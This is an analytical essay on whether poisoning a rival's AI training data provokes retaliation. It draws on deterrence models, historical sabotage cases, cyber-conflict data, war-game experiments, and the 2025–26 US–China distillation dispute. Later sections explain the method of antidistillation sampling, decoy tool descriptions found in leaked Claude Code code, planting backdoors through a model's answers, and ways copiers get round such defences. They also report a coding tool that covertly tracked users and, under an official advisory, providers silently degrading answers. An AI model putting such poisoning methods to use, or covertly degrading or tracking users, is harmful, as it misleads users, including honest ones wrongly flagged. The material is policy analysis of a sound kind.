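| Some false alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | about 1.9 | Yes |
| More false alarms | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | about 0.64 | No |
| Impatient states | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| More false alarms, with self-contamination | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 0.80 | Yes |

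A 30 percent chance of an alarm is enough to sustain restraint when there are no false alarms. False alarms weaken restraint because an attack adds less to the risk of an alarm, which might have sounded anyway, and because peace is less valuable when it will probably end soon whatever the states do. With these numbers, restraint fails once the chance of a false alarm, q, passes about 16 percent.

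State B could easily exceed that rate. If it investigates 20 ordinary faults in a period and has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for an attack, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A test that misclassifies only 1 percent of ordinary faults could therefore still be too unreliable to support restraint.

Even when the threat of retaliation deters both states in the game, restraint may not last long. When q is 0.1, neither state has a reason to attack, but the first false alarm comes after ten periods on average and starts permanent poisoning even though neither state attacked. A temporary response would do less damage after a false alarm, but it would also deter attacks less, so it could not restore restraint where the permanent threat fails.

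Slow discovery has the same effect as impatience. Suppose d is 0.9 for one year, there are no false alarms, and each period lasts as long as it takes to discover the poisoning. If discovery takes four years, d for the whole period is about 0.66 and restraint barely holds. At five years, d falls to 0.59 and restraint fails. A backdoor that State A plants for a war many years away is therefore difficult to deter by threatening retaliation.

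#### What self-contamination adds

Suppose each attack also damages the attacker's own AI, causing a loss of b. The attacker's gain becomes g − b, which replaces g throughout the condition. If b is 0.5, the gain from attacking falls from 1 to 0.5. Mutual poisoning also becomes more harmful, which raises the expected loss from attacking from 0.64 to 0.80. Because this loss exceeds the gain, attacking is no longer worthwhile, even though q is still 0.2.

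This makes restraint more plausible for public data than for closed military networks, where an attack does little harm to the attacker's own AI. If b were larger than g, neither state would want to attack or retaliate in kind, so the victim would need to threaten something else, such as sanctions.

### When the alarm is secret and there are several suspects

Covert poisoning violates several of the game's assumptions, most importantly that both states see the alarm and know that restraint is over. State B might find the marked photographs and tell nobody, perhaps to protect an informant or to watch State A's operation. If State B then secretly poisons State A's data, State A may not notice, or may believe that State B struck first. Each state might then act on suspicions that the other knows nothing about.

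Secrecy also weakens the threat before any attack takes place, because State A cannot learn to expect retaliation that it never detects. The game treats p as fixed, but State A can lower it by choosing a method that is harder to discover. State B may have no access to State A's data, in which case it cannot carry out the punishment. The two states may also gain and lose different amounts, so a threat that deters one may not deter the other.

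Another assumption is that only one state could be responsible. Baliga and colleagues instead model a victim that faces several potential attackers and sees an imperfect clue about whether an attack took place and who carried it out. The victim gains from punishing the right state and loses from punishing the wrong one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough.

If State A attacks more often, State B becomes more inclined to blame State A for any attack it detects, and less inclined to blame State C. State C can then attack more safely, even if it never communicates with State A. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a victim should not concentrate only on its most aggressive enemies, because other states can attack while those enemies get the blame. They also find that attackers prefer to imitate states that are aggressive or easy to identify.

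#### Why better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how detecting more attacks can lead to more attacks. Iran, the victim, retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. In each period, Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-third chance of getting an opportunity to attack. At first, Iran detects two-thirds of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, while half the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli.

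Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76 percent sure that Israel did it, which is just sure enough for it to retaliate. Attacks that look Saudi must be Saudi, so Iran retaliates for those too.

Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. The effects follow in turn:

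1. Most attacks that look Saudi are now really Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence about attacks that look Israeli falls to 62 percent, and it stops retaliating for them as well.
4. Israel also begins to attack at every opportunity.

Attacks now take place in 67 percent of periods, up from 43 percent. State B could see a similar rise in attacks if it bought a filter that found more of State A's altered photographs but made them look like State C's work.

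The model predicts that most improvements will reduce attacks. Better detection does so if State B remains just as able to identify the source of whatever it finds, and reducing false alarms always helps. Better detection can lead to more attacks when the newly discovered ones are unusually hard to attribute, which could well be true of poisoned data that has passed through several datasets and suppliers.

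More precise attribution can also weaken deterrence. In another of their examples, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only some North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials become less confident that North Korea attacked and retaliate less often, so North Korea's probability of attacking rises from one-quarter to one-third. The same could happen if investigators knew how State A usually alters labels, because they might clear it too readily when they didn't find that pattern.

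#### Choosing how to retaliate

The model also implies that being able to retaliate in kind can weaken deterrence. Gaining a more destructive way to retaliate always deters more attacks, but gaining a milder one can deter fewer. A victim unsure whom to blame may choose the milder option because a mistake would be less serious, and attackers know this. If State B would otherwise have imposed severe sanctions, the option of quietly poisoning State A's data could make State A more willing to attack.

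A victim can do better by committing in advance to retaliate more strongly after some kinds of evidence. Baliga and colleagues find that this commitment makes every potential attacker attack less, although the best policy may require retaliating less when the evidence is ambiguous. A state can't easily make such a commitment with a secret poisoning programme.

These results depend on attackers knowing at least roughly how well the victim can detect them, and on the victim wanting to punish an attacker once it is sure of the attacker's guilt. A government might prefer to do nothing if it feared harming its own AI or revealing how it had discovered the poison.

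### Competitors who corrupt what they share

A related problem arises when rivals build a model together. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model updates to a central server, which combines them. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if every participant wants a good result for itself and a poor one for the others.

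In the simplest version of the model, participants report an average from their own data, and the server averages the reports. A participant can add a random error to its report and then subtract the error's effect from the result it gets back, so only its competitors are harmed. As long as a participant gives any weight to the shared result, the others gain by corrupting it further. Dorner and colleagues prove that no stable outcome keeps everyone's corruption within limits. Most states could not remove the effects of their own poison so precisely once it had spread across the web, so the risk of contaminating their own AI should restrain them more than the model suggests.

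Dorner and colleagues' remedy is to fine participants whose reports are far from the average and share the money among the others. The fine is a constant multiplied by the square of the distance from the average. With three participants, honesty becomes stable once the constant exceeds one-third, on a scale where money and accuracy have equal value. With only two, no fine of this kind can work, because both reports are equally far from their average and the server cannot identify the false one. In experiments on handwriting recognition and the analysis of tweets, large enough fines made almost complete honesty the most profitable choice.

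If fines are impossible, the server can send less accurate results to participants whose reports look suspicious. This works only if those participants rely at least partly on the shared result, because a participant that ignores it can corrupt it without limit and lose nothing.

Rival states have no such server. Nobody can see every contribution to the open web or fine a government for publishing a false page. The participant that ignores the shared result resembles a state that trains its military AI entirely on closed data. A rival's threat to poison public data in return would do little to restrain such a state.

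## What earlier sabotage and cyberattacks show about retaliation

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of two militaries poisoning each other's AI, though two states could have done so in secret. Corn and Jensen cited commercial incidents to argue that attacks on AI were more than theoretical. Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, treated the poisoning of military AI as a coming danger, and Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, described his forecast of such attacks as speculative. Older forms of sabotage offer some evidence of how victims respond, but in each case we have to consider what the victim would have done without the sabotage.

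### Stuxnet and Iran's response

The clearest sign of retaliation followed the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges. A timeline by Anderson and Sadjadpour for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists several events in 2012. In April, malware hit Iran's oil industry. In June, a *New York Times* reporter revealed details of the American and Israeli operation against the nuclear programme. In August, an attack destroyed data at Aramco, the Saudi oil company. In September, hackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic to make them unusable.

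A leaked document gives stronger evidence of motive than dates alone. The US National Security Agency (NSA) prepared it in April 2013 for a meeting with its British counterpart, and The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) quotes from it. The NSA wrote that intercepted communications indicated the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks.

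This is good evidence that Iran retaliated, although it comes from one side's intelligence service. It doesn't isolate the effect of Stuxnet, because Western action against the nuclear programme also included economic sanctions. Iran was already hacking for other reasons too. Its first known espionage campaign came to light in July 2012, before the bank attacks began. Stuxnet probably made an attack on the United States more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

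Iran did not retaliate in kind for Stuxnet, which secretly broke machinery inside a guarded plant. Its attacks on the banks blocked public websites. As of 2013, the NSA had no indication that Iran planned a destructive attack on an American or British target. A state whose AI has been poisoned might likewise attack whatever it can reach, which may not be the attacker's AI.

The Aramco attack looks more like imitation. It destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers, four months after Iran's own oil industry suffered a similar attack. The NSA had never seen Iran carry out such an attack before, and wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Competition Between the United States and Iran* describes the Aramco attack as retaliation too, but the passages in The Intercept use that word only for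 the bank attacks. The Intercept links the malware in Iran's systems to the United States and Israel, but Iran wiped Saudi computers. If a victim of data poisoning responded the same way, the attacker's allies might suffer first.

President Obama feared that if the United States admitted using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks, according to a *New York Times* report that The Intercept quotes.

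### American hacking tools in Chinese hands

The victim of a cyberattack can sometimes copy the attacker's tools as well as the idea. According to *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the American security company Symantec, a hacking group of that name used tools from the Equation Group, which is widely linked to the NSA. Researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

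Buckeye used DoublePulsar, an Equation Group tool, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and against a Belgian educational institution an hour later. It did not get the tool from the Shadow Brokers, who leaked it only in April 2017, and its version seemed to be newer than the leaked one. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have built its version from traces of an Equation Group attack in captured network traffic. The company found less support for the possibility that Buckeye got the tool from a poorly protected server or an insider. In a press release carried by Scoop, *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec called this the first case it had seen of attackers recovering unknown tools used against them and using them on others.

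If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, this is a case of imitation, with no sign of revenge. Buckeye had been spying since at least 2009, mainly on American organisations, so it did not need an American attack to prompt it. It is known to have used the copied tools against targets in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, probably to steal information. The American operation may therefore have made Buckeye's attacks more effective while having almost no influence on whether it attacked anyone.

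Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its tools until at least September 2018. The Shadow Brokers' leak did far more damage. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), attackers used some of the leaked tools in WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in losses. Those losses followed from the NSA's failure to keep its tools secret, so they don't show that using a cyberweapon always lets others obtain it.

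Poisoned data would be easier to recover than DoublePulsar but harder to reuse. If State B finds the marked photographs, it already has the files. But it could use them against State A only by getting them, or something similar, into State A's training data, whereas Buckeye could attack any computer with the same Windows weaknesses. State B would probably learn more from how State A got the photographs past State B's checks.

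### Faulty technology for the Soviet Union

A victim that never notices sabotage can neither retaliate for it nor copy it. This may be what happened in the Farewell affair. Farewell was the code name of Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed some 4,000 documents to French intelligence. In 1981 France told the United States about him. His material included a list of Western technology the KGB still wanted to steal.

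In January 1982, Gus Weiss, an official on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed that the CIA supply altered versions of items on the list that would seem genuine on arrival but fail later. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that altered computer chips entered Soviet military equipment, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss says the Soviets never detected the operation. He had argued beforehand that it would succeed even if they did, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen.

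The method closely resembles data poisoning, because the victim collected the corrupted material itself and trusted it. No Soviet reply is known, but this is weak evidence about whether sabotage provokes retaliation, because if Weiss is right, the Soviets did not know there was anything to retaliate for. They would also have struggled to reply in kind, since Soviet computing was more than a decade behind and American engineers therefore had little reason to copy Soviet chips. China and the United States now build on each other's AI models, which gives both sides an opening that the Soviet Union lacked.

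American officials were themselves responding to the theft of Western technology. Their response, like Iran's in 2012, took a different form from the original offence. Here the theft clearly made the sabotage more likely, because the operation depended on Soviet agents taking what the CIA offered.

Supplying false information can also help the victim. The Intercept describes a later CIA scheme to set back Iran's nuclear programme with false engineering data, which may instead have given the Iranians useful information. A forged design has to be largely correct to be believable. Poisoners face a similar problem, since a large set of good photographs with a few poisoned ones may improve the rival's classifier in every situation except the one the attacker cares about.

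#### The disputed pipeline explosion

The most famous part of the Farewell story, a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, is also the least certain. Thomas Reed, who served on the National Security Council at the time, wrote in a 2004 memoir that software supplied by the CIA had caused it. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported the claim before the book appeared, and Corn and Jensen repeat it as fact. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but describes no explosion.

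Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the region's KGB office, rejected Reed's account in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He knew of only one explosion there that year, in April 1982, and said that a government commission had blamed poor construction. Workers had left out a bend to protect the pipe from temperature changes and weights to hold it down in the marsh. The pipe rose to the surface and expanded on a warm day, then snapped in the cold of the night, and the fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and repairs took a day.

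The KGB officer's explanation is detailed, although he might not want to admit that the CIA had fooled his service. April was also only three months after Weiss made his proposal, which left little time to prepare the software, pass it to the KGB and have it installed. Reed, however, placed the explosion in the summer. Researchers had filed freedom-of-information requests about it by 2013, but Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) reported no documents. The claim that faulty technology was supplied therefore relies on a participant's account, and the explosion remains unproven.

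### Sabotaged ammunition in Vietnam

The United States ran a greater risk of harming its own side in Vietnam. In Project Eldest Son, a secret American unit planted cartridges and mortar rounds made to explode inside the enemy's weapons. *Eldest Son* (Plaster, 2008), an account by a member of the unit, gives the total altered as 11,565 rifle rounds and 1,968 mortar rounds. By July 1969 the unit had planted 3,638 of these rifle rounds and 821 of the mortar rounds. It never left more than one bad cartridge in a magazine, so that a search after an explosion would not find a second.

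The unit forged documents about poor quality control to encourage North Vietnamese soldiers to blame their Chinese suppliers. Radio intercepts later showed that senior commanders were worried about exploding weapons, Chinese manufacturing and sabotage. Plaster regards the project as a success, although he admits that one can never be quite sure with this kind of deception.

American troops sometimes used captured weapons, so the military warned them that enemy arms were badly made, without revealing the operation. Some soldiers ignored the warning, and one American was seriously injured when his captured rifle exploded. After that, the unit itself stopped using captured ammunition and bought its supplies through a Finnish dealer. In November 1968, anti-aircraft fire hit a helicopter carrying seven cases of the altered mortar rounds. The rounds detonated, killing everyone on board, including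 eight American soldiers.

This is the best older example of self-contamination, because American soldiers were hurt without the enemy deciding to retaliate. Poisoned data could spread further than a cartridge, which explodes only once. But State A could recognise the photographs it had altered, whereas an American soldier could not identify a bad cartridge by sight.

Eldest Son is much weaker evidence about retaliation. Plaster describes no North Vietnamese attempt to sabotage American ammunition, but the two sides were already at war and had plenty of other ways to hurt each other. British forces had also planted explosive cartridges decades earlier, in what is now Zimbabwe in the 1890s and in north-west India in the 1930s, so even if North Vietnam had done the same, it need not have learned the idea from the Americans.

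### Counting cyber incidents between rivals

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often sabotage provokes retaliation, because people remember the dramatic ones. Political scientists have therefore tried to count cyber incidents. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found that 20 of 126 active rivals had engaged in cyber conflict, most of it limited. In Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Spillover*, they linked three of 110 incidents to further international tensions. Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, which uses data for 2000 to 2016, concludes that cyberattacks neither lead to nor deter further attacks.

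A later version of the dataset covers 2000 to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* lists 433 incidents, while Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) list 429. Espionage accounted for 61 percent and simple disruption for 28 percent. Only 10.7 percent, or about 46 incidents, were more serious attacks that degraded a system. None scored above six on a ten-point severity scale. Data poisoning would usually belong with the 46 more serious attacks. That is a small sample for estimating how victims respond, especially since few if any of those attacks targeted the data behind an AI system.

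The debate over escalation continues despite the low numbers. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) describes pessimists who point to attacks on hospitals, elections and Ukraine's power grid, and optimists who reply that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with conventional weapons. Both can be right, because states can do each other growing harm through computers without firing a missile. An exchange of data poisoning would fit that pattern.

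#### Why secret replies are missing

Researchers can count only incidents that become public. Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk?* (2013) warned that data gathered from media reports were very likely biased for this reason. The later dataset adds technical reports, but it still depends on public attribution.

Secret retaliation would be missing from the public record unless somebody exposed it. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) describes an NSA document showing that Iran had discovered more American hacking tools in 2012, and that the United States and Britain had worked together to contain the damage. The public learned of this only in 2015, because the document leaked.

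Suppose 100 acts of sabotage provoke 40 secret replies, and outsiders discover one reply in ten. A researcher who knew about all 100 attacks would find only four replies and would put the rate of retaliation at 4 percent instead of 40. Outsiders who see a reply but not the attack that provoked it can also mistake the retaliating state for the aggressor.

The datasets also have gaps because they count only incidents between rival states. This approach misses much of cyber conflict, in which companies and other non-state groups are often important, according to a review in H-Diplo/ISSF (2016). A state might retaliate through such a group, or poison data held by a company rather than a ministry. The datasets are fairly good evidence that open, large-scale retaliation for cyberattacks is rare, but they provide very little evidence about whether secret poisoning would provoke the same in return.

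### Experiments and war games

In experiments, no replies are missing, because the researcher invents the attack and records every response. Most experiments have found restraint. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described crisis games in which players representing Beijing preferred to wait and gather intelligence. In a related survey of 800 people, 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose an aggressive response.

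A simulated crisis between two invented nuclear powers produced even less escalation, with only 20 of 400 participants preferring it at first. Among participants who saw no sign of cyber activity by the rival, 57 percent of those with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 percent of those without. Having a mild weapon may therefore make people less inclined to use a severe one. That would reduce the danger of war, but it could also make data poisoning an attractive way to retaliate.

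Other surveys suggest that people do prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack. In experiments reported in The World's *Ladder Theory, Part II* (2022), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans generally preferred cyber retaliation and supported stronger measures as an attack became more severe. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to support military force after a cyberattack than after a comparable attack by other means. Researchers call this gap a firebreak because it may stop a conflict from spreading from computers to conventional weapons.

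How people respond also depends on what they know about the attacker. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people who compared scenarios, such as one in which American intelligence was 70 percent sure that China was responsible and one in which it was 40 percent sure that Britain was. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) argue that support for retaliation depends more on an attack's covertness, meaning how certain attribution is and when it comes, than on the type of attack or the damage. If so, the months or years needed to trace poisoned data would affect support for retaliation as much as the harm the data does.

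#### The West Point experiment

The most detailed recent experiment separates uncertainty about who attacked from deniability, since an attacker can deny an attack even when everyone knows who did it. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to an attack on American forces in Somalia. In every version, the casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and who carried it out: Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor.

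Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from the insurgents to the state behind them. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack and 5.0 percent after an armed attack. The measure causes some of that gap, because cadets who read about an armed attack by Iran's army had no way to escalate further. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with what random choices would produce. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent chose to escalate, compared with 43 percent expected from random choices. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent did, compared with an expected 29 percent.

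Deniability also led cadets to prefer milder responses. When Iran's army carried out the attack, 27 percent wanted to strike Iran with physical force, but only 7 percent did when Iranian-sponsored insurgents carried it out. The most common response to a cyberattack was a cyberattack on insurgents. Even so, about a third of cadets chose physical force after a cyberattack.

This is some of the best evidence that people favour retaliating in kind, but it probably overstates how often a state would do so after its AI was poisoned. The cadets knew an attack had taken place and could choose a cyberattack from a list, whereas State B might not know it had been attacked or have the access needed to retaliate in kind.

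Research on denials is less consistent. *Denying the Obvious* reports that reactions were calmer when an attacker denied its role, even though nobody believed the denial. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect. The West Point study varied the attacker and its weapons rather than what a government said afterwards, so these results do not directly contradict it.

#### Would other countries show the same restraint?

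Many of these participants were American, and the United States may be unusual. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* suggests that American players may tolerate cyberattacks because their country has superior conventional and nuclear forces. A weaker state might feel less secure. The article also suggests that virtual attacks arouse less fear and anger than physical ones, an explanation that could apply to any country. If that is the reason for restraint, the restraint might end once a poisoned system had killed people.

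Players in war games have also been cautious about attacking first. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a game at the US Naval War College in which officers limited their use of cyber operations because they feared retaliation. For data poisoning, the fear of retaliation could matter more than any actual retaliation.

### Which kinds of poisoning fit the record

Poisoning that visibly ruins a system's accuracy most resembles Stuxnet. The damage gives the victim a reason to investigate, and a leak or an intelligence success may then identify the attacker. The Iranian case suggests that retaliation is then a real danger, though the target may be banks or an ally rather than the attacker's AI. Public data is easier to reach than a closed network, so a victim that did retaliate with poisoning might respond to an attack on a vehicle classifier by planting false material in the public data that civilian chatbots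 use.

A dormant backdoor is more like the altered Soviet chips until the attacker uses it. When Weiss's chips failed, they could pass for bad workmanship. But if a classifier repeatedly ignores vehicles with the same painted mark, investigators have a pattern to follow.

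## The dispute over copied American models

Since early 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The dispute gives the American companies a reason to corrupt data they believe Chinese developers are collecting, and the Chinese government has threatened a response if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The dispute is therefore the closest current test of whether poisoning a rival's data leads the rival to do the same, though an imperfect one, because the main actors are companies protecting their products rather than armed forces preparing for war.

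### How a provider can spoil a copy

A company that wants to copy a model sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Specialists call the original the teacher and the copy the student. Answers that set out the reasoning step by step are especially useful for training.

The provider can close accounts it suspects, or hide the model's reasoning and return only a summary. It can also keep answering but change the answers so that they still look useful to a reader but are poor training data for another model. Savani, Trockman and colleagues presented one way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025).

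A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The method shifts the choice towards tokens that would harm a student. Since the provider cannot see the copier's model, it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. For each candidate token, it estimates how much training on that token would increase the proxy's error on a set of problems. If D is that estimate, the provider picks each token with a probability proportional to:

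(teacher's probability for the token) × e^(λD)

The provider chooses λ, which sets the strength of the effect. At zero, the answers are ordinary. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and only the second would harm a student. If λD is 0.7 for that token and zero for the others, its weight roughly doubles, and the probabilities become about 46, 46 and 8 percent. A reader may not notice the change, because all three tokens were plausible. But over thousands of answers, the student is trained on far more harmful tokens than ordinary answers would contain.

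The provider calculates once which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its error, and makes a second proxy with that change. If a token is more likely under the second proxy than under the first, training on it would increase a student model's error. This method avoids retraining the proxy for every candidate token, which would be far too slow.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on maths problems, using a student from a different family of models than the proxy. Students trained on the altered answers did markedly worse than students trained on ordinary answers from an equally accurate teacher. However, the teacher's own accuracy fell as λ rose, so anyone who received strongly altered answers would get worse service. The models had only a few billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen to a leading Chinese developer.

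Copiers may also get round such a defence. In 2021, researchers built a "nasty teacher", an image classifier that stayed accurate while its outputs misled "student" models trained on them. The next year, another team found training methods that recovered much of the students' lost performance. Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect defences of this kind, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from America's NSA, CISA and FBI.

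#### Who gets hurt

A false web page can mislead anyone who trains on it, but altered answers reach only the accounts that the provider flags. Altered answers from Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, harm developers who copy the model and ordinary users flagged by mistake. They do not harm a Chinese developer that does not copy Claude.

Those mistakes could be common. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag about 21,600 copiers and 10,000 honest users. Nearly a third of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to honest users. SitePoint, a website for software developers, mentions that people who were copying nothing have complained of worse answers, but says nobody has verified the complaints.

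Altered answers could also harm the United States, because American companies run Chinese open-weight models, which would be worse if their developers had trained them on those answers.

A provider could go further and use its answers to plant a backdoor. Getting access to a rival's training data is usually the hardest part of a poisoning attack, and the provider would already have that access. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, ordinary-looking lists of numbers were enough to teach a model to answer in German, but that model began as a copy of the one that generated the lists. A Chinese student model would start out different from its American teacher, so the same method might not work.

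### Anthropic's report and the decoys in its code

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges.

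Anthropic could identify who was copying its models much more easily than a victim of data poisoning could identify the attacker, because a copier has to send requests repeatedly and each request leaves a record. Anthropic compared internet addresses, account details and the timing of requests, and says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these findings, because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records.

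Separating copiers from other customers is harder. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic altered every answer sent to such a network, it would also mislead people who had only bought cheap access.

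Anthropic said in the same report that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making them worse for legitimate customers. Five weeks later, on 30 March, it accidentally revealed what one of these safeguards might look like. It released a version of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, with a file that let outsiders read the source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the leak exposed more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error.

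The code contained a setting for "fake tools". Claude Code normally gives the model a list of the tools it may use, such as one that reads files. With the setting on, Anthropic's server would add descriptions of tools that do not exist. Someone who recorded the traffic to train a competing model would also record the fake descriptions, and that model might learn to call the fake tools.

The leak is good evidence that Anthropic had built a way to corrupt copiers' training data. It does not show how often the company used it, because Anthropic could switch the decoys on and off remotely. It also does not show that any Chinese company trained on the decoys or that any model got worse. The setting covered only Claude Code sessions connected directly to Anthropic, so it would have missed copiers who reached Claude through another company's cloud service. Once the code was public, copiers could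 learn how to avoid the decoys.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) mentions speculation, prompted by the leak, that Claude Code slips fake training data into its responses to suspected copiers. But the leaked setting added decoys to the instructions that accompany a request, not to the responses.

### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that the laboratory behind Alibaba's Qwen models had used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The alleged number of exchanges was well above the total for all three companies in the February report.

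About a week later, developers reported that Claude Code had been checking users' time zones and network connections and adding hidden markers to the requests it sent to Anthropic. The markers could help identify users linked to China. An Anthropic employee called this "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that the employee also said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had been planning to remove the feature.

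Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code at work. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 10 July. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, saw the internal notice of 2 July, which cited "back-door risks". People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that this phrase referred to the hidden tracking, so Alibaba was using the term in its everyday security sense, not for behaviour learned from poisoned data.

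SitePoint dates the ban to July 2025, almost certainly by mistake. It says it could not verify the dates, and Reuters and the South China Morning Post both reported the ban as news on 3 July 2026.

The timing suggests that the decoys had little to do with Alibaba's ban. The fake-tools setting had been public for three months by then, but the tracking for only a few days. The effect of the tracking is harder to separate from that of Anthropic's accusation, since both became public within about ten days of the ban. Alibaba may have been protecting its code, responding to the accusation or promoting its own tool, Qoder, which it told staff to use instead. The ban did Anthropic little harm, because the company already prohibited Chinese firms from using its models.

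### Washington's advice and Beijing's answers

The two governments became more directly involved in July 2026, when Washington threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for allegedly stealing American technology. Days later, on 27 July, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The ministry's claim, introduced with "it is understood", was much vaguer than Anthropic's, which gave counts of accounts and exchanges.

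The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the American advisory on 8 September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They did not say that Beijing had ordered the copying.

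The advisory recommends three immediate actions for American companies: detect suspicious activity, alter responses and share information with one another. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make copying less worthwhile. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies want companies to do this without telling the user, and only when a company is highly confident that a request is malicious. A high threshold would protect more innocent users, but it would also let more copying through.

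Three government agencies have now openly encouraged companies to corrupt data that they expect Chinese developers to train on, which is a significant step. But the stated purpose, to reduce the benefit of copying, is much more limited than Conti's proposal to make a rival's weapons fail, and the companies decide whether to follow the advice.

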